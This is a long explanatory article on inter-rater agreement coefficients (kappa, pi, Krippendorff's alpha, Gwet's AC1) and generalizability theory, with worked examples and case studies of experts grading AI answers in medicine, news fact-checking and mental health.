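Each rater flagged 20 answers here, so kappa is also 0.50. The two coefficients differ when one rater is stricter. Suppose both raters flag the same 10 answers, Rater 1 flags another 20 and Rater 2 flags no others. They disagree on 20 answers, pi is 0.38 and kappa is 0.41. If each rater instead flagged 10 answers that the other did not, they would still disagree on 20, but kappa would be 0.38. Kappa is thus slightly higher for the pair with a systematic difference in severity. Kappa is never lower than pi, as Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) note in their review of nine coefficients, *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*.

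Klaus Krippendorff, a content analyst, considers this a serious flaw in kappa. In most studies of AI answers, the purpose of measuring agreement is to find out whether another rater would have given the same labels. A difference in strictness then counts as disagreement, so pi or a related statistic is usually the better choice. In practice, pi and kappa are close unless the raters use the labels at very different rates.

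### More raters, ordered labels and gaps

Joseph Fleiss extended the calculation to more than two raters in 1971. For each answer, he calculated the share of rater pairs that agreed. If two of three raters flag an answer, one of the three pairs agrees, so that answer scores one third. *A*ₒ is the average of these scores over all answers. *A*ₑ is the same as for pi, with *p* taken from all the raters together. With more than two labels, *A*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share.

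The coefficient usually called Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. For that reason, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) call it Fleiss' K in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. It allows different people to label different answers, but every answer needs the same number of labels.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

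*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two labels for the same answer. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of answer or rater. In the example, the raters disagree on 16 of 100 answers, so *D*ₒ is 0.16. The pool has 40 flags and 160 passes, so the chance of drawing one of each is 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199), or about 0.322. Alpha is 1 − 0.16 / 0.322, again about 0.50. The only difference from pi is that Krippendorff draws the second label without putting the first one back, which hardly matters with 100 answers.

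What makes alpha more useful than pi is that analysts can choose how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, any two different labels disagree by 1. For an ordered scale, Krippendorff measures the distance between two levels by how many labels lie between them, including half of the labels at each end. If *n* with a subscript is the number of labels at a level, the squared distance between levels *c* and *k* is

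$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

Suppose the raters in the example had used the EBU's three levels, giving 100 "no issues", 60 "some issues" and 40 "significant issues" labels. The distance is 80 between "no issues" and "some issues", 50 between "some issues" and "significant issues", and 130 between the two extremes. The distances are squared, so a disagreement between the extremes counts 2.6 times as much as one between "no issues" and "some issues".

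Suppose two raters grade 100 answers. They agree on "no issues" for 42 answers, "some issues" for 20 and "significant issues" for 12. They split between "no issues" and "some issues" on 10 answers, between "some issues" and "significant issues" on 10, and between "no issues" and "significant issues" on 6. Alpha is 0.58 when the order of the levels is ignored and 0.66 with the ordinal distance. If the 6 splits between "no issues" and "significant issues" had been between "some issues" and "significant issues" instead, ordinal alpha would have been 0.81.

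In both versions, though, the raters disagree about whether 16 of the answers have a significant issue, and alpha for that yes-or-no question is still 0.50. An ordinal coefficient can be high even when raters often disagree about the one distinction that determines the headline result.

Alpha can also handle missing labels, since it uses every answer that has at least two labels. Answers with more labels contain more pairs, so Krippendorff divides the weight of each pair by the answer's number of labels minus one, which makes each answer count in proportion to its number of labels. Zapf and colleagues tested this by randomly deleting labels from simulated data. With half the labels missing, alpha was off by less than 1% on average. Fleiss' K, which they could calculate only by discarding every item with a missing label, was about 25% too low.

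In real data, labels are seldom missing at random. If raters skip the answers they find hard, the remaining labels will probably show more agreement than the full set would have, and alpha can't correct for that.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet objected to the way kappa treats chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) explains that kappa's *A*ₑ is calculated from all the labels, as if raters had assigned every one at random. But raters don't guess every label, for example when they can see that an answer names a dead Pope as the current one.

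Gwet therefore assumed that raters either know the right label or guess, and that agreement by chance can happen only when at least one of them guesses. With two labels, a guess produces agreement half the time. *A*ₑ is then half the share of answers on which somebody guessed. Nobody knows that share, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the raters used the two labels, dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by its largest possible value, one quarter. This gives

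$$A_e = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4p(1-p) = 2p(1-p)$$

In the example, *A*ₑ is 0.32, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.76. For more than two labels, *A*ₑ is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) notes that *A*ₑ cannot exceed 0.5. Gwet's AC2 is a version of AC1 for ordered scales that gives partial credit for near misses.

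AC1 sensibly assumes that raters guess only some of the time, but its estimate of how often they guess is strange. It implies that at least one rater guessed on 64% of the answers in the example. If half of all labels were flags, it would imply guessing on every answer, even for two raters who agreed perfectly. Tian and colleagues also point out that AC1's chance term, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two independent raters with the same rate would *disagree*. For a yes-or-no label, the chance terms of pi and AC1 therefore add up to 1.

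### What happens when errors are rare

Suppose the raters check another 100 answers, where errors are rarer. They both flag the same 2, each flags 4 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 90.

| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | Each rater flags 20 | Each rater flags 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | 84% | 92% |
| Scott's pi | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.50 | 0.29 |
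| Cohen's kappa | *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for pi, without replacement | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Percent agreement and AC1 rose, while the other three measures fell by about two fifths. For kappa, agreement expected by chance rose from 68% to 88.7%, leaving only 11.3 points of possible agreement beyond chance, of which the raters achieved 3.3. For AC1, expected agreement fell from 32% to 11%, so the correction for chance is smaller and AC1 is closer to percent agreement.

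When two raters flag equally often, kappa is the number of flags they share beyond chance, divided by the most they could share beyond chance. With 20 flags each, 4 shared flags are expected by chance and the raters had 12, so kappa is (12 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.50. With 6 flags each, 0.36 are expected by chance and they had 2, so kappa is (2 − 0.36) / (6 − 0.36) = 0.29. In the second case, the 90 answers that both raters passed barely affect kappa but account for most of AC1.

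Two simpler figures, positive and negative agreement, separate these parts. Positive agreement, the share of all flags that the other rater matched, falls from 24 out of 40 (60%) in the first set to 4 out of 12 (33%) in the second. Negative agreement, the same share for passes, rises from 90% to 96%. The raters in the second set agree less about which answers are wrong and slightly more about which are fine.

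Kappa stops working when a rater gives every item the same score. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, one on which raters agreed about 13 of 14 models and one on which they agreed about all 14. Zero is correct for the first if one rater gave every model the same score. It can't be correct for the second, because with perfect agreement kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one score and undefined (zero divided by zero) if they used only one. The software probably reported the undefined result as zero.

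### The dispute over rare labels

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two "paradoxes" of kappa in 1990. First, raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa because one label dominates. Second, kappa can be higher when raters use the labels at different rates, as with the stricter rater above. Feinstein and Cicchetti recommended reporting positive and negative agreement alongside kappa.

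Gwet proposed AC1 as a solution. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared the two coefficients on pairs of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. In several cases, one clinician diagnosed a single patient with a disorder and the other diagnosed nobody, so they had no diagnoses in common. Those pairs still agreed on 88% to 90% of patients, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 between 0.86 and 0.89. The paper recommends AC1 partly because it stays close to percent agreement. That is a weak reason, since the coefficients are used because percent agreement can mislead.

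In 2013, Xinshu Zhao, Jun Liu and Ke Deng argued more broadly that the usual corrections for chance assume raters deliberately label much of their material at random, which honest raters don't do. Their criticism also covered AC1, whose chance term depends on assumptions about random labelling too.

Krippendorff defends alpha on the grounds that researchers need to know whether they can rely on the data. If nearly every label is the same, the data contain very little evidence that raters can tell a bad answer from a good one. Two raters who read every answer carefully and found no errors would produce the same labels as two who passed everything unread. In 2002, Helena Kraemer and colleagues similarly observed that high reliability in medical measurements is hard to achieve when the subjects are all much alike.

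Menzner and Leidner's simulations support this side of the argument. The simulated raters assigned labels at random, with a 20% chance of a "yes" for each label. The pi-type coefficient averaged about zero, as it should, but AC1 averaged 0.53. AC1's formula gives even higher values for rarer labels. If two people each flag 6% of answers at random, their expected AC1 is about 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 in the table.

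Other simulations favour AC1, but they can't settle the question because their results depend on how they define "true" agreement. For example, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares coefficients across a million possible two-by-two tables and finds that AC1 does much better than kappa. Its benchmark is G, which for two labels is twice the percent agreement minus one, so the test favours coefficients that stay close to percent agreement, as AC1 does.

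Still, the critics are right that a low kappa on a rare label doesn't show that the raters are bad at their job. Two raters who each label 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently agree on 82% of answers, whatever share of the answers contain errors. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the answers contain errors but 0.12 if only 2% do, although the raters are equally accurate in both cases. AC1 also changes, rising from 0.64 in the first case to 0.77 in the second.

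However, Krippendorff is right about the data. Among 1,000 answers with 20 real errors, each of these raters would flag 18 of the errors and 98 sound answers, so about five out of six flags would be false alarms. Anyone who used those flags to estimate an error rate or pick out bad answers would be badly misled, and the 0.12 is a better warning of this than the 0.77. For a study that publishes an error rate, this seems to matter more.

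### Two cases from 2026

In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts graded a language model's summaries of Italian court decisions. Both experts scored the same 28 legal issues on nine qualities, from 1 to 5. AC2 was between 0.93 and 1.00 for every quality. Weighted kappa, which also gives credit for near misses, ranged from −0.11 to 0.74 and was undefined for one quality because both experts gave every issue a 5.

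The −0.11 was for the form of the summaries, where the experts gave identical scores in 22 of 28 cases and AC2 was 0.98. With average scores of 4.86 and 4.93, this is possible only if one expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and all other scores were 5. The experts agreed that the summaries were well written but picked different ones as slightly weaker.

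Piccioli and colleagues treat kappa as uninformative here and prefer AC2. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that the experts were satisfied overall, but the scores would be useless for finding the weaker summaries. Their weights also make AC2 generous on a five-point scale, because a one-point difference counts as 94% agreement. When the experts rated how general or specific the model's wording of an issue was, they gave the same score in only 18 of 28 cases, yet AC2 was still 0.93.

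Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, studied how chatbots answer questions about disputed inventions, such as who invented the radio. Two language models labelled the answers, but agreement is calculated the same way as for human raters. One label, "erasure", marked answers that presented one inventor as settled fact and mentioned no rival. The two models agreed on 97.0% of about 62,000 answers, with a kappa of 0.60. Guey and colleagues attribute the modest kappa to "the rarity of erasure rather than disagreement".

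That is only partly right. The two figures imply that both models marked about 24 of every 1,000 answers as erasure, and that only one of the two marked each of about 30 others. When at least one model saw erasure, the other disagreed more than half the time. AC1 would have been about 0.97, which would have hidden this disagreement.

In the same study, percent agreement was a poor guide to kappa. When the models sorted answers into three levels, from erasure to fully contested, agreement was only 79.1%, but kappa was 0.61. When they recorded which inventors an answer named, agreement was 98.4% and kappa was 0.95.

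### Where the cut-offs come from

Krippendorff usually advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data below 0.667. These thresholds come from a policy that he and his colleagues adopted for a study of television violence in the 1960s. People less often quote his further point that the threshold should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

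Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the best-known scale for interpreting kappa in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions, but recommended them as a useful guide. Other statisticians chose different cutoffs. Wongpakaran and colleagues compare three scales, and a kappa of 0.76 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's, "good" on Douglas Altman's and "excellent" on Fleiss'.

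None of these scales accounts for how common the label is. Agreement between the two imaginary raters who are right 90% of the time would drop from "substantial" to "slight" just because errors became rarer. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that a scale for kappa doesn't carry over to AC1. On Landis and Koch's scale, the raters with 6 flags each have "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. A researcher can nearly always describe agreement favorably by calculating both and reporting only the higher one.

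A fixed threshold can still be useful if a team chooses it before seeing the labels, because this prevents the team from deciding afterwards that whatever agreement it got was good enough. The team should apply the threshold to the whole confidence interval, or at least check where the interval falls. *NewsBench*, for example, reported an interval of 0.52 to 0.83 for state control of news outlets, which covers all three of Krippendorff's categories.

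### Confidence intervals

When a label is rare, one or two answers can change its agreement coefficient a lot. In the study by Wongpakaran and colleagues, one pair of clinicians assessed 19 patients for histrionic and antisocial personality disorder. They agreed on one positive diagnosis for each disorder. They disagreed about one patient for histrionic disorder, which gave a kappa of 0.64, and about two patients for antisocial disorder, which gave a kappa of 0.44.

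The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate this uncertainty. A computer draws 100 answers at random from a set of 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all the labels for an answer together. It then calculates the coefficient for this new set, including the agreement expected by chance, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

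In the set where each rater flagged 6 answers, only 2 answers have flags from both. About 13% of the bootstrap samples will contain neither of them, and kappa for those samples will be zero or slightly negative, so the bootstrap interval must start at or just below zero. Tian and colleagues give an approximate formula, which produces an interval of −0.07 to 0.65 for this set and 0.29 to 0.71 for the set with 20 flags each. AC1 for the rarer error has a much narrower interval, from about 0.84 to 0.97, but it includes the 0.87 that random flagging would produce.

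Widely used add-ons for SPSS and SAS can give inaccurate bootstrap confidence intervals for Krippendorff's alpha. They include a procedure Krippendorff proposed, which draws from the pooled pairs of labels and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Zapf and colleagues found that with 100 units, this procedure's 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Drawing whole units instead brought the figure close to 95%.

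If several answers belong together, the computer should draw them as a group. For example, four assistants' answers to the same question may share the same difficulty, so a team grading them should draw whole questions. Otherwise the interval will probably be too narrow. Even a correct interval of this kind reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of answers, not how much the result would change with two different raters.

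### Which figures to report

For a rare yes-or-no label, the most useful figures to publish are the four counts of answers flagged by both raters, only the first, only the second, and neither. Anyone can calculate every two-rater coefficient from these counts. The text should give positive and negative agreement, and alpha or kappa with a confidence interval. AC1 can be reported alongside them but shouldn't replace them. Menzner and Leidner recommend naming the main coefficient in advance, which removes the temptation to pick the highest.

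The overlap set also needs to be large enough to contain some errors. If each rater flags 6 of 100 answers, halving the width of kappa's confidence interval would take about 400 answers. A team could instead add doubtful answers, as in a pilot, but kappa would then describe agreement on that mixture. To estimate agreement on ordinary answers, the team would have to weight the results back to the original proportions.

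For an ordinal severity scale, a report should include the full table of one rater's levels against the other's, and ordinal alpha with its interval. It should also give alpha for the yes-or-no split behind the headline figure, such as "significant" against everything else, because that alpha can be 0.50 when ordinal alpha is 0.81. If the team uses weighted kappa or AC2 instead, it needs to state the weights.

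When many raters have each labelled only some of the answers, alpha is the natural choice, with the ordinal distance if the labels have an order. Readers need to know how many answers had one label, two labels or more, and why any labels were missing. If raters could choose "don't know", the report should say how often they did and give alpha both with "don't know" counted as a separate label and with it left out. A large difference between the two values would suggest that raters were skipping the answers they were most likely to disagree on.

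## Why qualified experts disagree

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree, but it doesn't show why. Suppose two journalists give different labels to the answer with the false claim that buying disposable vapes would become illegal. One may be stricter about every answer, or they may be equally strict overall but differ about this error. Or one may have been tired and would choose the other label next week. More training might fix a general difference in strictness, and a new example in the codebook might settle how to label the vapes error, but neither would help much with a tired rater.

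Generalizability theory is a method for separating these kinds of disagreement. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s for educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the marker as well as the work. Older test theory combined everything that could distort a mark into a single error term. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a tutorial first published in 1992, shows how to split that error by source.

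### The four parts of a label

Let a label be 1 if the rater found a significant error and 0 if not. The label that rater *r* gives answer *a* on one occasion *o* is

$$X_{aro} = \mu + \nu_a + \nu_r + \nu_{ar} + e_{aro}$$

Here *μ* is the average label, and each of the other terms is a deviation from it. If the deviations are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the labels:

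$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{ar} + \sigma^2_e$$

| Part | What it measures | What a team needs in order to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| σ²ₐ (answers) | Differences between answers that raters in general see | At least two raters for each answer |
| σ²ᵣ (raters) | Rater severity, a rater's general tendency to label strictly or leniently | Raters who label the same answers, or who each label a large random share |
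| σ²ₐᵣ (raters by answers) | One rater is harsher than another on this answer but not on others | The same raters labelling the same answers at least twice |
| σ²ₑ (occasions) | One rater gives the same answer different labels at different times | The same repeated labels |

If each answer has only one rater, the team cannot separate the four parts. An answer labeled bad may be bad, or a strict journalist may have rated it. If every answer has two raters but no rater labels more than one answer, the team can separate σ²ₐ from the rest, but it cannot separate rater severity from raters' differences over particular answers.

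Even when all raters label all answers, a single round of labels can't separate raters' consistent disagreements about particular answers (σ²ₐᵣ) from random error (σ²ₑ) (Verhelst, 2004, *Generalizability Theory*, written for language examiners). A rater who passes an answer that everyone else fails may have a settled view of it or may have misread it. To find out which, the team has to ask the same rater again, preferably after enough time for the rater to forget the first label.

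The differences that σ²ₐ measures are "real" only in the sense that raters share them, so a mistake that every rater makes also counts as a real difference.

How a team should spend its money depends on the size of each part of the variance. Suppose that answers account for 40% of the variance, severity for 10%, raters by answers for 30% and occasions for 20%. A single label is then 40% signal. Averaging the labels of three different raters divides all the error by three, which raises the signal to 67%. Having one rater label each answer three times reduces only the error from occasions, which raises the signal to 46%.

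Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, finds the same pattern in simulated ratings by language models. A rater who is consistent from one day to the next may still disagree with other raters. Asking one model five times raised the reliability of the average rating from 0.74 to 0.78, while asking three models once each raised it to 0.87.

Whether a rater's severity counts as measurement error depends on how the team uses the labels. If the same raters grade every answer, a strict rater lowers all the grades by about the same amount, and the ranking of the answers hardly changes. The AI's measured error rate does change, so a study that publishes that rate has to treat severity as a source of measurement error.

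### Physicians and HealthBench

The largest attempt to apply this method to graded AI answers concerns medicine. It uses HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to test language models. For HealthBench, physicians judged whether a model's response met a given criterion, such as recommending emergency care when the user needed it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 criteria. About 94% of the cases had exactly two physicians. The physicians judged that the response met the criterion 77% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

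Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the labels into a physician component, a criterion component and a residual.

| Source | Share of label variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

Differences between individual physicians explain very little of the disagreement. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes reduced the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Training physicians to be equally strict would therefore have barely reduced disagreement here. Yes-or-no questions about specific criteria probably give a grader's general strictness less influence than a five-point scale does.

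The criterion affects the label more because some criteria are easier to meet than others. But physicians may still agree about a criterion that most responses fail. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed whether physicians disagreed on a case, rather than which label they gave, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

The researchers found little else that predicted a split. Disagreement varied only slightly between medical specialties. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty agreed no better than others, though this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. Criteria worded as value judgements produced somewhat more disagreement than those worded as facts or procedures, but this difference explained about 1% of the disagreement. A model that used the length of the response, the wording of the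 criterion and similar features was only a little better than chance at identifying the split cases. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance.

Physicians split more often on middling responses than on clearly good or bad ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since a response that everyone passes can't have a split vote. Borgohain and Mariathas reduced this overlap between quality and disagreement by leaving each case out of its own quality measure, and quality then explained about 3% of the disagreement.

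### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% using terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises level noise as differences between people's average judgments, pattern noise as differences in how they respond to specific cases, and occasion noise as variation within one person. These correspond to σ²ᵣ, σ²ₐᵣ and σ²ₑ, respectively. On this reading, the physician's 2.4% is level noise and the entire residual is pattern and occasion noise.

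The residual can't be only noise, however, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose one response tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another tells the user to rest. Two physicians who agree perfectly will pass the first response and fail the second. The criterion and the physicians are the same, so the difference between the responses falls into the residual.

Figures from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, show how much this can matter. Verhelst reports a study in which four raters marked students' answers to 15 reading questions. In Australia, differences between the questions accounted for 19% of the variance, differences between the students and between their individual answers for about 73%, and everything involving the raters for only about 8%. An analysis with terms for just the rater and the question would have left a residual of 81%,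 almost exactly the HealthBench figure, even though the raters hardly disagreed.

The HealthBench physicians disagreed much more than the PISA raters. The published averages are enough to estimate roughly how much of the residual is disagreement, but that estimate is not a result from the paper.

1. With a pass rate of 77%, two labels drawn at random from the whole collection differ with a probability of 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.354.
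2. Two physicians who judge the same case differ with a probability of about 0.220.
3. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.220 / 0.354, or 0.38.
4. The variance of a yes-or-no label is half the probability that two labels differ. The total variance is about 0.177, of which 0.110 lies between physicians judging the same case. That is 62% of the total, leaving 38% between cases.
5. Differences between criteria belong to the 38% and physicians' severity belongs to the 62%. Subtracting them leaves about 22% for other differences between cases and about 60% for disagreement that severity doesn't explain.

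| Source | Approximate share of label variance |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 16% |
| Other differences between cases, which physicians share | 22% |
| Physicians' overall severity | 2% |
| Physicians' disagreement over particular cases, including changes of mind | 60% |

The 0.220 is a model's average over the criteria and may differ a little from the raw rate. Using 22.5% instead would lower alpha to 0.36. Physicians who are strict about one criterion and lenient about another create more uncertainty. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, it accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. If that is right, about 8 points move from criteria to disagreement, and the residual consists of roughly 30 points of shared differences between cases and 52 points of disagreement.

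In either version, at least a quarter of what looked like noise is probably a difference in quality that physicians could see. But most of the paper's conclusion still holds, because more than half of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about particular cases, and differences in how strictly physicians grade overall account for only about 4% of all disagreement.

None of the physicians judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement would disappear if they looked again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians reading chatbot answers are similarly inconsistent, a large part of the 60% may be occasion noise, which no codebook could remove entirely.

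### Missing context

The clearest clue to the cause of the disagreement comes from labels that physicians had assigned to some of the prompts in a separate process. The labels distinguished uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as uncertainty caused by missing context or ambiguous phrasing, from uncertainty in medicine itself. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare 8,526 cases.

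| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could reduce | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty, the kind more information could resolve, multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55 (confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. In a separate set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when the prompt lacked context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%).

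Unsettled evidence need not divide experts, because they can agree that it is unsettled and that a good response should say so. But when a question leaves out details, they may in effect judge different situations. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight, one physician may picture a toddler and want the model to ask for the weight. Another may picture a ten-year-old and accept a general answer with a warning to check the packet.

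There are two reasons for caution. First, the categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so missing context, as these labels measure it, can't be the main cause of the large residual. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that a label for the whole prompt is too coarse, since missing information may matter for one criterion and not for another. Second, their published comparison doesn't hold the criterion constant. Physicians disagreed most, on 30% of cases, in the group of criteria about seeking context. If prompts with missing context were mostly judged on whether the response asked for it, the difficulty of making that judgment could explain some of the difference.

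### Fact-checkers and the word "most"

Experts also disagree when they check single claims against the evidence, though this task should leave less room for imagination. For *NewsBench*, experts checked about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events and reached an alpha of only 0.39 (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). They agreed far more when they sorted sources by type.

Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former or serving government leaders set the project's standards, and subject specialists did most of the labelling. For this task, Wilde and colleagues chose specialists with fact-checking experience. A language model first extracted the claims. The experts saw each claim with the user's question, the full answer and its date, and they could look for evidence elsewhere. They had to label each claim "true" or "false", reserving "false"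 for claims that the evidence clearly contradicted. Ambiguous or legitimately disputed claims counted as true.

The sample deliberately contained 20% unsupported claims. If each expert also marked about 20% as false, an alpha of 0.39 would mean that two experts disagreed on roughly one claim in five. When one marked a claim false, the other would have agreed only about half the time.

Wilde and colleagues had the experts record their reasoning as well as their labels. They report that most of the disagreement came from how strictly the experts applied the standard rather than from different views of the facts. Their example is the claim that most countries openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same speeches and votes and still disagree about whether they justify "most". The paper gives no other example and no count, so it is hard to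 judge how large a share "most of the disagreement" was.

The explanation is plausible, partly because the rule creates a difficult threshold. The *NewsBench* experts had to decide whether each doubtful claim was *clearly* contradicted. Unlike the raters in the study by Niwa and colleagues, they had no label for claims that the evidence didn't settle. A third label would probably have reduced the effect of some disagreements on the error rate.

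In the same project, experts agreed fairly well on a question that sounds subjective, whether answers were politically neutral (alpha was 0.72). They followed a flowchart that sorted the user's question by type and then applied specific rules to it. The two coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the tasks had different samples, but it looks as if detailed rules can matter more for agreement than whether a question is about facts or values.

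Strictness in this sense also isn't necessarily rater severity. An expert may be strict about quantities and relaxed about dates, and that disagreement would appear in σ²ₐᵣ. *NewsBench* doesn't publish the breakdown needed to distinguish the two.

### Three psychiatrists

The disagreement seems more fundamental in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers by four language models to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

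Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is σ²ₐ divided by the sum of all four parts. It ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI's role) to 0.30 for active listening. For correctness it was 0.20, so only a fifth of the variance in those scores came from differences between answers that the psychiatrists agreed on. Averaging each answer's three correctness scores would raise this to 0.43. The correctness scale mixed truth with consequences, because an error got a lower score if it could affect what the user did. The psychiatrists also gave mostly high scores for correctness, which left little variation between answers for them to agree on.

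The three psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD. On average, a score was 0.60 points away from their mean for the suicide answers and 0.46 for the ADHD ones. The answers that most needed dependable grades were therefore among those with the least dependable ones, although the gap is modest and there were only 36 answers of each type.

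After the rating, Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and found that each had a fairly consistent approach. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a model usually can't know.

These approaches produced conflicting scores on boundaries. Expert C gave 92% of the answers a 2, while Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low.

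A simpler explanation is that some raters were stricter than others. If one rater gave every answer a 2, another gave every answer a 3 and the third gave every answer a 4, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they never ranked two answers in opposite orders. C gave nearly every answer a 2, so A's score made little difference to C's. This would account for the paper's observation that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4. Much of the disagreement here apparently came from differences in the raters' general standards, unlike in HealthBench.

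The codebook probably made the disagreement worse. Level 2 combined having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer that had no disclaimer but didn't overstep fitted no level properly. Level 4 required a "clear role statement", so C was arguably following the text more closely than A. Raters would probably have agreed much more if they had judged separately, yes or no, whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care where needed.

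Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, because one expert would have had to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Splitting the question wouldn't settle how much a missing disclaimer matters, as they rightly say, but it would confine the dispute to that point, and someone who disagreed with C could recalculate the scores.

The evidence for three coherent philosophies is also weaker than the paper suggests. It describes Expert C as seeing the answers as both more harmful and less adequate than the others did. But on the published harm scales, 5 means no harm, and C gave the highest scores, at 4.73 and 4.78. Unless the psychiatrists used those scales the other way round, C considered the answers safer than the other two did. With only one psychiatrist for each approach, it is also impossible to tell whether an approach reflects a school of thought or one person's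 habits. The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have found principles to explain scores they had already given.

Expert B said raters disagree partly for a simpler reason: they have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." This also applies to the HealthBench prompts with missing context, and to the EBU's journalists when they decided whether an error could materially mislead "the reader".

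### Noise or information

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want organisations to reduce this kind of variation. Their standard example is a court where two judges would give the same defendant very different sentences. The outcome then depends on which judge is available, which is unfair even if nobody knows what the right sentence is. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects performance and that the rest is noise. The argument also applies to expert grading, because a published error rate shouldn't depend on which journalist graded which answer.

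Others think that treating disagreement as noise discards useful information. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticised the assumption that every item has one true label. They traced disagreement to ambiguous material, unclear guidelines and differences between labellers. Barbara Plank has argued that variation in human labels is often a property of the task and shouldn't simply be removed. Valerio Basile and colleagues want evaluations to model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. If seven raters out of ten call a comment offensive, we learn more about how people will receive it from the split than from the label "offensive".

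The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly have different tasks in mind. Some tasks require a single decision, such as a court's choice of sentence. As Borgohain and Mariathas note, the research on preserving disagreement has dealt mainly with subjective tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or what sentiment it expresses. Grading AI answers combines several tasks, and neither view suits all of them.

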